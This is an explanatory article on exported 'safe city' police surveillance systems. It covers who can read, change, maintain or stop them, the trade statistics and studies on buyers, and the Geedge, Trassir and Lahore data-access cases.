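# Exported AI surveillance systems and who controls them

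## What is sold, and which parts of it can be controlled from outside?

A safe city system is a police network that joins street cameras, recognition software, databases and a command centre. Governments in many countries have bought one from a foreign company (the supplier), which builds the system and usually maintains it for years. The buying state owns the system, but the supplier, the supplier's home state (the country whose laws and government the supplier answers to) or an intruder may also have access to it or control over it. The buying state's own courts may or may not be able to inspect it. Technical details that differ from city to city determine who can see the data, change the software, keep the cameras running or switch them off.

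"Safe city" is an industry term with no fixed list of parts. According to Lechner Knowledge Center's *Huawei*, an entry in a Hungarian catalogue of smart-city products, the package that the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei sells under this name consists of a network, video storage and search, a program for managing the cameras, a command centre, police radio and alarms. CSIS's *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, a 2019 study from a Washington think tank, used a broader definition, counting any agreement that used the name or included even one of the public-safety products on Huawei's list, such as cameras or number-plate recognition. Lahore, in Pakistan, has a large system, with 8,000 cameras, 2,000 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and 400 staff to watch the footage, according to Arup, the engineering firm that advised on it.

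### One face, one camera

Software can recognise a woman walking past a police camera outside a railway station only if she crosses what British police call the zone of recognition, the space in which the light and focus are good enough. The College of Policing's *Terminology*, a glossary from the professional body for police in England and Wales, explains that this zone is usually smaller than the whole picture.

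The camera is a small computer that runs on firmware. NIST's *firmware*, a glossary entry from the American standards institute, defines this as programs and data stored in hardware that the device cannot alter while running them. The maker can replace the firmware with an update, which gives it a point of control, meaning a place from which someone can read, alter or stop a system. The city has other points of control because it owns the pole and pays for the electricity, and anyone with the camera's password can log in. Since 2018 Huawei has also sold a "software-defined" camera that can load different software and algorithms after installation, so inspecting one on delivery does not show what it will do three years later. Some of its models are for "face capture" and others for "face recognition", which suggests that part of the recognition can happen in the camera.

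The woman's picture then travels over a network of cables or radio links. The city may own this network, or a telephone company may run it. According to the Kenya National Assembly's *Report of the Departmental Committee on Administration and National Security* (2014), the operator Safaricom was to build a separate mobile network for the Kenyan police and hand it over, sharing only masts and similar structures with its commercial service. Whoever runs a network can shut it down, but watching the video is harder if the devices encrypt it before sending it, as the Kenyan planners intended.

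If the network is connected to the internet, that connection is another point of control, because cameras can use it to reach outside servers. Two laboratories tested cameras by Hikvision and Dahua, the big Chinese makers, for the broadcaster RFE/RL (2024). One Dahua model from 2019 kept sending encrypted data to an outside server after the testers had switched off its cloud connection. Because the data were encrypted, the test establishes only that something left the camera. On a network with no internet connection, the same traffic could not get out.

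Video is then stored, either in recorders near the cameras or in a data centre. Surat Municipal Corporation's *Bid for Annual Maintenance Contract for CCTV Surveillance System* (2026), a tender from a city in western India, lists 103 video recorders and a central store of 528 six-terabyte disks for 3,202 cameras. The length of time footage is kept is a setting. Huawei put the limit for its Belgrade system at one year, according to *Huawei knows everything about cameras in Belgrade* (2019) by the SHARE Foundation, a Serbian digital-rights group. The article relies on a Huawei case study that disappeared from the company's website soon afterwards. The police or the city usually own the disks, but the person who can open the files may work for another organisation.

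Police staff reach the footage through video management software, which collects, stores and searches the pictures from many cameras. Dahua lists live viewing, playback, event handling, storage management, and face and number-plate recognition among the functions of its version. This software is probably the most valuable point of control in the chain, because an administrator's account can open every camera in the system, whereas a camera password opens only one. Huawei advertises a platform that takes up to 500,000 cameras. The police normally hold administrator accounts, and the engineers who maintain the software often do too.

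To recognise the woman, the software finds her face in the picture and computes a face template, a list of numbers that represents her features. Each recognition algorithm makes its own kind of template. The College of Policing warns that if the police change the algorithm, they must compute every template again from the original photographs. The company that wrote the algorithm therefore controls this step, wherever the servers are.

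The software compares her template with a watchlist of face templates, which the police usually compile from a much larger collection of photographs. Anyone else with the right to edit the watchlist could add her or remove a suspect without people in the street noticing.

Each comparison yields a similarity score. According to the College of Policing's *Live facial recognition*, a score above a set threshold produces an alert, a notice that the software may have found a match. A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also flags more innocent ones, and British police measure both effects. If ten people on the watchlist walk past and the system correctly flags nine, the true recognition rate is 90%. If it wrongly flags one passer-by in every thousand, the false alert rate is 0.1%. At a station with 50,000 passers-by a day, that means 50 people wrongly flagged. A police administrator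 normally sets the threshold, though the supplier's engineers may choose its default value.

Last, an officer compares the two pictures and decides whether to stop her. According to the British government's guide *Police use of facial recognition*, if she matched nobody, the police blur her face and delete her biometric data immediately. They must delete false alerts within 31 days. The British police have adopted these rules, but the technology does not enforce them. Hikvision's sales brochure *Safe City Solution* offers a search through all the faces that the cameras have captured, and Huawei claims to return results in seconds from a store of some 100 billion face records. Where the police keep such a store, anyone with access to the search page can still find the woman next month, even if she set off no alert today.

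### Whose servers, and whose engineers

Most of this chain, from storage onward, runs on servers. A buyer may keep them in its own data centre, say in the basement of police headquarters. Or it may rent the service, so that the footage or the templates go to the supplier's cloud, meaning data centres that the supplier or a cloud company runs for many customers. Huawei Cloud, for instance, offers cities an operations centre with video analysis as a cloud service. Renting spares the city the work of running servers, which is hard for a police force with few computer staff.

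Neither a product's name nor the ownership of the building reliably shows which arrangement a city has. Huawei calls CloudIVS a "cloud" platform but also sells it as boxes that can sit in the customer's own building, and a customer needs only one to start. In Serbia, the state owns the national data centre in Kragujevac, but according to the think tank CEPA, Huawei signed a contract with the centre for equipment and data storage. Even a system that keeps all its footage in the country may have a small part abroad. Lithuania's Ministry of National Defence examined Hik-Connect, the phone app for operating Hikvision cameras, in *Assessment of the video surveillance cameras*. It found that the app connected to servers in China, Thailand, Singapore and Ireland, and registered numbers that identify the phone and its SIM card.

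These systems also need people to maintain them, and the Surat tender describes that work in detail. Surat's network is municipal and its equipment list includes no face-recognition servers, but any large camera system needs the same upkeep. For three years the winning contractor must repair or replace every faulty part, keep spares in stock, install software updates, run the databases and backups, and manage the firewall between the system and the outside. Six of its engineers must work on site. Surat Municipal Corporation sets deadlines of four hours for a broken recorder and six for a broken camera, requires data-centre equipment to run more than 97.5% of the time, and deducts money for failures, up to a tenth of the contract's value.

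Two clauses matter more for control than the repair times. The contractor manages the user names, roles and passwords for the servers, applications and storage, so a firm hired to fix cameras can in practice open the footage, and only a secrecy clause restrains it. The contractor must also get the fix for any new security threat from the original manufacturer. Any firm with enough experience of large camera networks may bid, not only Hikvision. But the cameras and video management software are Hikvision's, the servers come from the American company HPE and the firewall comes from Fortinet, and each manufacturer writes the updates for its own product. The city supplies the connecting network and must agree before the contractor carries out a major update that interrupts service.

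Kenya's system cost 12.7 billion shillings to build, and five years of maintenance cost another 2.2 billion. The parliamentary committee was reassured that Safaricom would only design and build the system, and that the police would then run everything themselves. Five years of paid maintenance doesn't quite fit that assurance, because outsiders have to return to do the work. In some systems, the supplier's staff can do maintenance remotely, repairing or updating the system over a network without visiting the site. This is cheaper and faster than sending an engineer, and it keeps a connection open from the supplier's offices to the city's servers.

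### Four powers, and the ways in

The word "control" runs together four powers that different parties may hold.

Reading the data means seeing or copying footage, templates and watchlists. Someone could do this for years without the police noticing any effect. Changing the software means altering what the system does, for example by installing new firmware or adjusting a threshold. Keeping the system working takes spare parts, licences and people who understand it. If the buyer loses these, the system fails slowly, one camera after another. Stopping the system can take a second. A kill switch does this remotely, though a police officer in the server room could also do it by pulling out a cable.

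Where the servers stand changes who holds each power:

| Power | Servers in the buyer's data centre | Servers in the supplier's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the data | The police, plus any maintenance staff with accounts | The same people, plus whoever runs the cloud |
| Changing the software | The maker writes updates; the buyer can refuse or delay them | The supplier can change its servers without a visit or, unless the contract forbids it, without asking |
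| Keeping it working | The buyer provides power and network, the maintenance firm repairs | The supplier runs the servers; someone still has to mend the cameras |
| Stopping it | The buyer can cut the power; an outsider first needs a way in | The supplier can close the account; the buyer can disconnect its cameras |

One weakness can give an attacker several kinds of control. The Lithuanian testers found that a Hikvision camera protected login passwords with MD5, an outdated method of scrambling, so an eavesdropper could intercept a password and decode it. The eavesdropper could then take over the picture, turn functions such as face recognition or sound recording on and off, or shut the camera down.

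People often call any such weakness a backdoor, which causes confusion. NIST's glossary defines a *backdoor* as an undocumented way of gaining access to a computer system, which would include a test account that an engineer forgot to remove. Definitions collected in the National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* are narrower, covering a hidden mechanism for getting around security controls or a vulnerability that someone designed on purpose. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates a deliberately hidden way into a system from an accidental flaw. Both let an intruder in, but they imply different things about the maker, and the code alone may not reveal which one it is. The MD5 weakness looks like poor engineering, and nothing in the Lithuanian findings shows intent.

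### Grades of evidence

In public debate about these systems, people easily confuse what a supplier could do with what it has done, so it helps to grade the evidence.

The weakest claim about outside control is that it is legally or technically possible. *China's surveillance ecosystem and the global spread of its tools* (Jili, 2022) reads China's 2017 national intelligence law as obliging companies to help state security bodies on request. Two law firms whose opinions Huawei used in its defence disagreed, and Jili replies that what the Chinese government can do in practice matters more than the wording of its statutes. That is a fair point, but it still concerns what could happen. Jili, who takes the danger seriously, also writes that no evidence on the ground shows systematic coordination between Beijing and Hikvision to steal personal data.

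An allegation is a claim by someone with an interest in the matter or without published proof. In a lawsuit mentioned by ProPakistani (2022), for example, Business Efficiency Solutions, which worked with Huawei on the Lahore system, accuses Huawei of creating backdoors. An admission comes from the party it embarrasses. Dahua conceded in 2019 that outsiders could reach audio recorded by its cameras even when the owner had turned audio off, according to the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT (2020). Companies tend to admit the fact but dispute the motive. Huawei acknowledged that it had put Wi-Fi cards in camera cabinets in Lahore and said they were for diagnostic information, according to a BBC report carried by Citi Newsroom.

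Leaked documents, such as the internal files of the Chinese network-surveillance company Geedge Networks that became public in 2025, are good evidence of what a company sold and planned, but weaker evidence of how its customers used what they bought.

A buyer's own test, like Lithuania's, is a different kind of evidence because other people can repeat it, but it applies only to what the testers examined. IPVM, a surveillance industry publication, pointed out that the Lithuanian testers analysed only European versions of the firmware and searched the Dahua camera for flaws less thoroughly than the Hikvision one. They found no direct vulnerability in the Dahua camera, though it periodically sent packets to servers in five countries, including China. The tests for RFE/RL are the same kind of evidence, but journalists commissioned them.

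The strongest grade of evidence is an observed event in a working system. ProPakistani reported that 2,500 of Lahore's 7,678 cameras were out of order in 2022. This shows that a large part of the system had stopped working, but not who or what stopped it. The lawsuit alleging a backdoor in the same system doesn't help explain the outage, since broken cameras are not evidence of a backdoor.

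## Who buys these systems, from whom, and why?

No public register lists the safe city systems that governments have bought from abroad, so researchers reconstruct the trade from contracts, press releases, news reports and customs records. The newest count is *Smart City Surveillance in Africa*, published in March 2026 by the Institute of Development Studies (IDS), a British research centre. In it, Wairagala Wakabi, Tony Roberts and their colleagues traced at least $2.1 billion of spending in 11 countries. Nairametrics' *Nigeria leads Africa's $2.1 billion AI surveillance spending with $470 million investment* (2026), an article on a Nigerian business site, gives their figures for nine of the countries. The last column below shows spending per camera.

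| Country | Spending (US$ million) | Smart cameras | Spending per camera (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 470 | 10,000 | 47,000 |
| Mauritius | 456 | 4,143 | 110,000 |
| Kenya | 219 | 2,000 | 110,000 |
| Zambia | 210 | 1,600 | 131,000 |
| Uganda | 189 | 5,000 | 38,000 |
| Senegal | 167 | 500 | 334,000 |
| Mozambique | 147 | 450 | 327,000 |
| Egypt | 58 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Zimbabwe | 10 | not known | not known |

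Senegal paid about 35 times as much per camera as Egypt. Camera prices surely don't differ that much between the two countries, so the contracts must cover different things. Kenya's police system, for instance, included its own mobile network. The dollar figures are also rough. For example, *Safety and regulating risks*, from the Institute of Development Studies, puts Zambia's spending at more than $250 million.

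CIPESA, an African internet policy organisation, says the real total for Africa is probably much higher because governments often keep surveillance spending secret and the study covered only 11 of 55 countries. *China's Smart Cities in Africa*, from the think tank CSIS, lists nine countries with Chinese-backed systems, and five of them (Botswana, Côte d'Ivoire, Ghana, Morocco and South Africa) are not among the 11. Guinea signed a $56 million contract on 13 March 2026, according to ADF Magazine, which the US military's Africa Command publishes.

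In 2023 China supplied 51% of Africa's imports of surveillance technology and 49% of Southwest Asia and North Africa's, according to customs records cited in China Observers' *Surveillance Capitalism with Chinese Characteristics?*. The European Union supplied 22% and 18% respectively, and the United States between 3% and 5%. Customs codes don't identify buyers, so the figures can include shopkeepers' cameras as well as police ones. They also leave out software delivered over the internet.

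*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), the widest count of deals, covers 1,636 sales of surveillance AI, mainly face recognition, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing ones between 2008 and 2021. China made 250 of these sales and the United States 215. China's share was about 15%, far below its share of African imports. Among smart city deals, the category closest to a safe city system, China made 158 and Germany 124.

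The economists started from the bibliography of Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), a Carnegie Endowment index. Feldstein, one full-time researcher and some volunteers had compiled the index as a snapshot of AI surveillance worldwide, whoever supplied it, and the bibliography covered 75 countries. Of its 1,300 sources, 313 recorded a sale that the economists could confirm. They then searched the websites and press coverage of every company Feldstein had named, and of the surveillance companies in a financial database. Software extracted the seller, buyer and year from each text, and a person checked the result. To see what the software missed, they read all 206 sources about Google that it had rejected and found two real deals.

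Other counts from around 2019 still circulate, and they disagree largely because each measured something different. *Dealing with Demand for China's Global Surveillance Exports* (Greitens, 2020), a Brookings Institution study, compares several. Freedom House discussed Chinese surveillance technology in 18 countries in 2018. In 2019, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute covered 43 countries. CSIS, which defined a safe city broadly, covered 52 that year, although it looked only for Huawei's agreements.

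Greitens used a stricter definition, counting a country only if it had bought a platform that combines data from many sources and feeds a police command centre. Buying Hikvision cameras alone was not enough. She still found at least 80 countries between 2008 and 2019, probably because her team looked for all Chinese suppliers and read sources in four languages. In 2018, Huawei claimed more than 700 cities in over 100 countries and regions. Greitens suspects the truth lies between the outside counts and Huawei's, since the company has a reason to exaggerate.

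### Do autocracies buy more?

*Chinese Surveillance Technology Spreads Around the World*, a chart reprinted by the Greek news site Proto Thema with figures from Feldstein's index, shows that 51% of liberal democracies use some form of AI surveillance, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. But rich countries buy more of most technology, and most liberal democracies are rich. Beraja and colleagues therefore asked whether autocracies buy more surveillance AI than would be expected from their wealth and other imports.

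For each pair of countries, they recorded whether one had sold surveillance AI to the other at all. They did the same for 16 categories of advanced goods in United Nations trade statistics, which cover fields such as robotics and genomics. Then they estimated an equation of this form:

chance of a trade link = a + b × (seller is China) + c × (product is surveillance AI) + d × (both) + controls

The controls include both countries' GDP and the distance between them. The estimate of d, which captures whatever is specific to China selling surveillance AI, is 0.474. Other exporters were about 36 percentage points less likely to have a link in surveillance AI than in another advanced technology, while China was about 12 points more likely (0.474 minus 0.356). No other country's d was within 10 points of China's.

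The paper also applies this comparison to buyers, grouping autocracies with weak democracies (countries that score below 7 on Polity, a democracy scale from −10 to 10). This group was 3.8 points less likely than mature democracies to import other advanced goods, but the gap was 3.3 points smaller for surveillance AI, which makes the two groups about equally likely to import it. The abstract describes autocracies and weak democracies as "more likely" to import surveillance AI, which is easy to misread because the claim is relative to their imports of other advanced goods. The average mature democracy in the sample made 18.2 purchases, and the average country in the other group made 8.5.

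The result about China's customers is stronger. China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy, compared with its other advanced exports, though the plausible range is wide, from 2 to 42 points. For American sellers the difference was close to zero. In deals from before 2018, China's figure was lower, at about 17 points, with a range that includes zero.

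Autocracies and weak democracies were also more likely to buy surveillance AI from China in years of greater unrest. The economists measured unrest with GDELT, a database that extracts events from the world's news, and compared each country with itself over time. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation went with a 7 to 10 percentage point higher chance of a purchase that year, or 4 to 6 points for smart city deals alone. They found no such rise in the years just before or after, in mature democracies, or in purchases from the United States. Chinese arms sales followed a similar pattern, but Chinese investment in infrastructure did not. Their measure of unrest is broad, covering news of demands, threats and sanctions as well as street protests.

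The sales data don't show how police forces used the systems they bought. They cover only announced deals, so secret sales are missing, and a system that never worked counts the same as one in daily use. They also include sales between private companies and some products that have little to do with street cameras, such as Israeli "digital intelligence" tools for Brazil's federal police. Beraja and colleagues found that elections became less fair in the autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese systems in years of unrest. They treat the purchases and the decline in fairness as likely results of a government's turn towards control, and don't claim that one caused the other. Purchases from American firms were associated with a decline of similar size, but that estimate is less certain. Of the 21 countries that bought the most from China during unrest, one later became a consolidated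 democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less, but these are too few cases to draw conclusions from.

By contrast, Greitens found little correlation between a country's level of democracy and its adoption of a Chinese police platform. *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) found that population, low income and earlier Chinese aid predicted Huawei projects, while regime type and coup attempts did not. The Carters suggest that face recognition follows a different pattern from Huawei's other business. That is a plausible explanation of their own result, since communications projects such as phone networks make up about 90% of the value of the projects they studied. It cannot explain Greitens's result, because she counted police platforms.

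The more likely reason is that the studies measured different things. Greitens recorded whether a country had a Chinese platform, while Beraja and colleagues tested whether it bought more than its wealth and other trade would predict. Without adjusting for wealth and trade, autocracies and weak democracies averaged 2.2 Chinese deals each and mature democracies 1.6, a gap that a yes-or-no count could easily miss. Chinese firms seem to sell to every kind of government, but moderately more to autocracies than to other countries of similar wealth.

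### Do governments behave differently afterwards?

The Carters tried to estimate how Huawei projects affected digital repression, using a record of 153 projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. They first modelled how digital repression changed over time in countries that had received no Huawei project. Then they used the years before each recipient's first project to estimate how that country responded to those common trends, and projected how its digital repression would have changed without Huawei. The estimated effect is the difference between the projected path and the actual one.

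In autocracies, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring all rose after a project worth at least $1 million, by 20% to 25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10% of that gap. In democracies the Carters found no clear or consistent effect, and those with strong courts, a free press and active citizens' groups seemed best protected. Their example is Costa Rica, the fourth-largest recipient. Its president quietly set up a unit that collected confidential personal data from other agencies. Prosecutors raided the presidential offices in 2020, and the president closed the unit. The Carters do not connect the unit to Huawei's equipment.

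The study supports a narrower conclusion than its title suggests, partly because all four measures concern the internet, not cameras or face recognition. The measures are also ratings by country experts, who might assume the worst wherever Chinese companies are active. The Carters checked for this and found that Chinese aid and weapons had no similar effect on the ratings. A government may also decide to clamp down and buy the equipment as part of the same plan, which is harder to rule out. The Carters allow for protests, coups and elections, but no dataset records when a government's intentions change, and the link that Beraja and colleagues found between unrest and purchases makes this more of a concern.

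They also had no comparison with similar equipment from another supplier. Repression did not increase with growth in broadband and telephone lines, which suggests that infrastructure in general isn't to blame, but an autocrat might have done the same with Swedish or American network equipment. According to the review *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries*, there is little direct evidence that Chinese products have more authoritarian potential than others.

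The evidence on street cameras consists mostly of case studies. The IDS researchers concluded that African governments frequently used systems sold for public safety against political opponents and peaceful activists, the South China Morning Post reported. Because the research has no comparison group, it can't show how much the cameras increased repression.

### Why suppliers sell and governments buy

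Greitens divides the reasons countries adopt Chinese surveillance platforms into "push" factors on China's side and "pull" factors on the buyer's, and finds evidence for both. Countries of strategic importance to China were more likely to adopt the platforms, and so were countries with high crime rates.

The Safe Philippines project combined Chinese financing with domestic policing goals. When China's president, Xi Jinping, visited the Philippines in November 2018, the two countries signed 29 agreements. Under one of them, Huawei and a Chinese construction company were to build a system of 12,000 cameras. China Eximbank, a state bank that finances exports, was to lend 19.1 billion of the 20.3 billion pesos, about 94% of the cost. The Philippine side aimed to cut crime by 15% and improve response times by 25%. Some legislators objected over privacy and cybersecurity, and the interior secretary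 promised that Filipinos would handle all the data.

Such loans are the usual arrangement in Africa, according to Semafor's *Africa's rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026). The IDS researchers, quoted in ADF Magazine, call them "conditional on the purchase of Chinese technology and services". The terms suit a government that has little cash and wants a system before the next election, but also tie it to the supplier for years.

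It is less clear whether Chinese lending influences the trade as a whole. The Carters found that countries with more Chinese aid received more from Huawei, but Beraja and colleagues found no such link for surveillance AI. The disagreement may be partly because the Carters used a database of Chinese development finance, which would probably omit a sale that a rich city paid for out of its own budget.

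The role of price is less disputed. Huawei's telecommunications equipment can cost as much as 30% less than its competitors', according to the Carters, who attribute part of the difference to subsidies and cheap state loans. Huawei's projects also went disproportionately to poorer countries, as one would expect if price matters to buyers.

Chinese suppliers also benefit from their home market. In earlier research, Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese companies that won police contracts gained access to government data, including street video, to train their software on, and became more likely to export. Other governments can therefore buy a product that Chinese police have already paid to develop. China has also built relationships with the people who use such products through police-training partnerships, which reach security agencies in at least 138 countries, according to China Observers.

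Huawei adjusts its sales pitch to the region. Greitens found that its marketing stresses extremism in the Middle East, crime in Latin America, and data management and the environment in Europe. Officials in Kenya, Ecuador and Myanmar have justified their purchases by the need to control crime and attract investment. City or regional officials often make the decision, rather than diplomats or security experts. American warnings about espionage may have had limited effect because mayors are accountable for local crime but not for countering foreign intelligence services.

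African leaders also choose Chinese systems because they are available and affordable and promise to fill gaps in infrastructure, according to DFRLab's *What is driving the adoption of Chinese surveillance technology in Africa?* (2023). A city with no fibre network, no command centre and few engineers can't easily connect one company's cameras to another's software, so it needs a turnkey system, which the supplier delivers complete and ready to run. Beraja and colleagues similarly found that countries without investment in their own AI industry bought more surveillance AI from China.

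Buyers have had little evidence that the systems cut crime. In 2020 Greitens described rigorous research on their effects outside China as "thin to nonexistent", although suppliers advertised successes in Kenya and Ecuador. Six years later Wakabi and Roberts found little evidence that digital surveillance reduces overall crime, according to ITWeb Africa's *Nigeria leads Africa in $470m AI surveillance spend*.

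### Suppliers outside China

Chinese companies supplied all 11 countries in the IDS study, but they were not the only foreign suppliers. Nairametrics reports that South Korea and Russia each supplied three of the 11, the United Arab Emirates two, and the United States, Israel, France, Spain, Iran and Japan one each. These counts don't show how much money went to each supplier country.

In Feldstein's index, the American companies IBM, Palantir and Cisco supplied 11, nine and six countries respectively. The German company Bosch equipped the bridge that links Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao, so China is also a buyer. Sweden's best-known camera maker, Axis, belongs to the Japanese company Canon, so its customers abroad have both the Swedish and Japanese governments to consider. According to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Russian exports of tools for controlling information, a broader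 category than cameras, are most extensive in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

Suppliers in democracies also have power over their buyers. Three of the 23 American companies in Beraja and colleagues' data have announced limits on sales of this technology. IBM restricts sales by type of regime, Microsoft does not sell to police departments, and Google does not sell to governments. A police force that had built its system around one of those products would have had no say in these limits, though many people would welcome them.

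In the Philippines, Huawei had a safe city project in one district of Metro Manila, while IBM worked on smart city projects in Makati, Cebu and Davao. A single system can also have several foreign suppliers. In Surat, the cameras are Chinese and the servers and firewall are American. Greitens notes that nobody has systematic data on which company supplies which layer of each city's system. Counts by country usually record the company that sold the main platform, and may leave out the makers of the cameras, the recognition software or the servers.

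## Can the supplier see the data?

The best evidence on what a supplier can see comes from Geedge Networks, a Chinese firm founded in 2018 that sells governments equipment to monitor and censor internet traffic. In September 2025 activists published about 600 gigabytes of its internal files, which show some of what ended up on its engineers' own servers. Geedge sells no street cameras, and the files do not describe any city's cameras, but they are relevant to safe city systems because the working arrangement is the same. A government buys a foreign company's equipment, installs it where everyone's data must pass, and depends on that company's engineers to keep it running.

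Police can also use the two kinds of surveillance together. Geedge's equipment can identify which mobile mast a phone is using, and police who know which phones were in a street at noon can compare them with the faces cameras recorded there.

### The Geedge files

Geedge's chief scientist, Fang Binxing, did much of the early work on the Great Firewall, the system China uses to censor its internet. According to *Geedge & MESA Leak*, Wu's analysis on the research site GFW Report, many of Geedge's developers came from the MESA Lab, a research group at the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. One of the lab's founding members became Geedge's chief technology officer, and the names of the lab's supervisors and students appear repeatedly in Geedge's code change logs. The published archive contains files from both organisations.

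Kazakhstan was Geedge's first foreign government client, according to Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes*. Ethiopia followed around 2021. Pakistan became a customer in 2023, after the Canadian company Sandvine withdrew from Pakistan. Geedge ran a pilot in Myanmar from June to November 2022, more than a year after the military coup, according to *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), a report by the covert activist group Justice For Myanmar. Lantern, which makes software to bypass censorship, notes a fifth customer country that nobody has identified.

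A group of newsrooms and human-rights organisations studied the documents for about nine months before the public release. After the release, in *Geedge Cases*, Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues extracted 6.9 million working domain names (the names of websites and servers) from the archive and tested them from inside China, Pakistan, Myanmar and Algeria. They found 298,955 censored names that appeared in neither of the two lists censorship researchers normally use, and that a forger would have had trouble inventing. In *Technical Analysis of the Geedge Networks Firewall Source Code Leak*, Ablove, Walker and colleagues (2026) examined the program code. According to Risky Bulletin's *Academics find source code overlaps between Geedge and China's Great Firewall*, they rebuilt the software of Geedge's main device and matched its behaviour to one of the three traffic-filtering systems that researchers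 have identified in the Great Firewall.

Geedge's device, the Tiangou Secure Gateway, sits in the data centres of internet providers. In Myanmar, equipment on a provider's optical cable sends a copy of the traffic to Geedge's computers, which identify the website or app each connection belongs to, filter the traffic and log it. The logs go to servers designed for searching large databases, and command centres in Yangon and Naypyidaw collect them from there. Justice For Myanmar counted installations in 26 data centres belonging to 13 providers.

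The states that buy this equipment run it day to day. Myanmar's National Cyber Security Center, which answers to the military government, runs the command centres. Pakistan's telecommunications regulator runs the Geedge-based system there, according to Amnesty International's *Shadows of Control* (2025). *Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) describes a program in which local staff choose which censorship-evading tools to block.

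Geedge nevertheless kept its own access. InterSecLab, the digital forensics laboratory that did the technical work on the files, found that company staff in China managed the customers' systems remotely, Global Voices reports. The laboratory also found that Geedge shared data on the customers' internet users with students at the MESA Lab. Tong and Cai also describe Geedge updating the core software from China.

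Sheffey and colleagues found traces of such access in the lab's own code folders, which contain lists of website names marked E21, the code InterSecLab had identified as Geedge's label for Ethiopia. One file name suggests a list of two million entries, and another includes the date 20 October 2022. The names appear to have been collected by tapping a network. When a browser opens an encrypted connection, it usually first sends the site's name unencrypted, in a field called the server name indication, so anyone who taps the line can collect the names without breaking the encryption. A ranking of those names shows which sites are popular in a country but not who visits them, so the lists alone are weaker evidence than InterSecLab's finding about users' data.

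In Pakistan the system handled data about identifiable people. Lantern, which examined the files itself, describes a component at a Pakistani site that took in login records from four mobile operators and matched each internet session to a phone number, updating the match about every ten seconds. Amnesty International also found that the system could show which phone and SIM card had visited a website. A Geedge engineer with an account on that server could have looked up an individual, although neither Lantern nor Amnesty describes anyone doing so.

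Evidence from Myanmar partly weakens the claim that suppliers have remote access. The network connecting the providers' sites to the command centres has its own physical line, and Justice For Myanmar concluded that it is probably cut off from the internet. In that case, an engineer in China could reach those sites only through a command centre that had a second, outside connection.

But Geedge also sent technicians to Myanmar under a three-year warranty that included monthly updates, and it expected the ministry to pay for two resident engineers afterwards. The leaked files include Geedge's ticket system and a recording of traffic to the search engine DuckDuckGo. Someone made the recording in 2024 on the network of Campana, a Myanmar provider, apparently as a test. Tests and repairs are an ordinary way for a customer's data to leave the country, because engineers often attach the samples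 they record to repair tickets, which the supplier keeps.

Geedge also pooled information from its customers. Tong and Cai describe a shared database, compiled from all the company's installations, of servers that people use to evade censorship. A server that the equipment discovers in one country can appear on blocklists elsewhere almost immediately. The customer governments benefit from this, but each also gives a foreign company information about its own citizens' behaviour.

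A state laboratory received some of the customers' data, so part of the Chinese state had access to it. There is no evidence that Chinese intelligence services asked for it. Tong and Cai found no explicit government directives in the archive, and neither Geedge nor China's foreign ministry nor its internet regulator answered reporters' questions, according to The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025). The leak is strong evidence of what the supplier could see and of some data it kept, but it reveals much less about what anyone in China did with that data.

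### Trassir in Ukraine

The closest parallel among camera systems is Trassir, video management software from the Russian company DSSL that Ukrainian businesses and public bodies used for years. In December 2023, Schemes, the investigative unit of RFE/RL's Ukrainian service, reported that thousands of cameras in Ukraine had run the software and that it had sent data through servers in Russia.

A camera behind an office router has no public internet address, so its owner cannot reach it directly from a phone. Software of this kind usually connects both the camera and the phone to a relay, a server run by the software company and often located abroad. For example, video may travel from a camera in Kyiv to a relay in Moscow and back to a phone in Kyiv. The company can see which cameras exist, their network addresses and when someone is watching. It can also see the pictures, unless the camera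 encrypts them with a key that only the owner has.

The Trassir case is strong evidence that data left the buyer's country, because this traffic can be observed on the network. Network measurements in Ukraine cannot show whether Russian officials watched the video, but officials would have had a legal route to it, since Russian law requires communications operators to give the security service, the FSB, access to their traffic. Footage that seemed harmless when a shop owner bought the system became far more sensitive once Russian troops crossed the border, because a camera above a shop door may show the road outside.

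### Lahore's records in Suzhou

Lahore's safe city system includes a Data Exchange System, a program that draws records from separate government agencies so police can search them together. Business Efficiency Solutions (BES), the company that supplied the program to Huawei, says these include identity-card, tax and criminal records. Access to this program is more useful to an outsider than access to any one camera, because it attaches names and addresses to the people in the pictures.

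BES, an American company, sued Huawei in a federal court in California in August 2021. It alleged that Huawei had made it install a copy of the program at a laboratory in Suzhou, China. Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper, quoted the complaint as saying that Huawei wanted the copy "not merely for testing purposes but with full access to data" in Lahore. BES said it had agreed because Huawei threatened to end the contract and withhold payment, and claimed to have the Pakistani government's approval.

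Huawei acknowledged that there was a copy in China but described it as a test version, physically isolated from the live system in Lahore. Both companies therefore agree that the copy existed but disagree about its contents and connections. Suppliers commonly keep a copy of a customer's software to reproduce faults and try out updates. The copy needs records to work on, and a careless supplier may load the customer's real database instead of inventing them. Physical isolation would rule out a live connection to Lahore, but someone could still have carried real Pakistani records to Suzhou on a disk.

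If Pakistan's authorities approved the copy, as alleged, the access was not hidden from the buying state, and the complaint's word "backdoor" is wrong in the narrow sense, though Pakistani citizens might still object. The Punjab Safe Cities Authority, which runs the Lahore system, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021 that it was examining the allegation and had so far found no evidence of data theft by Huawei.

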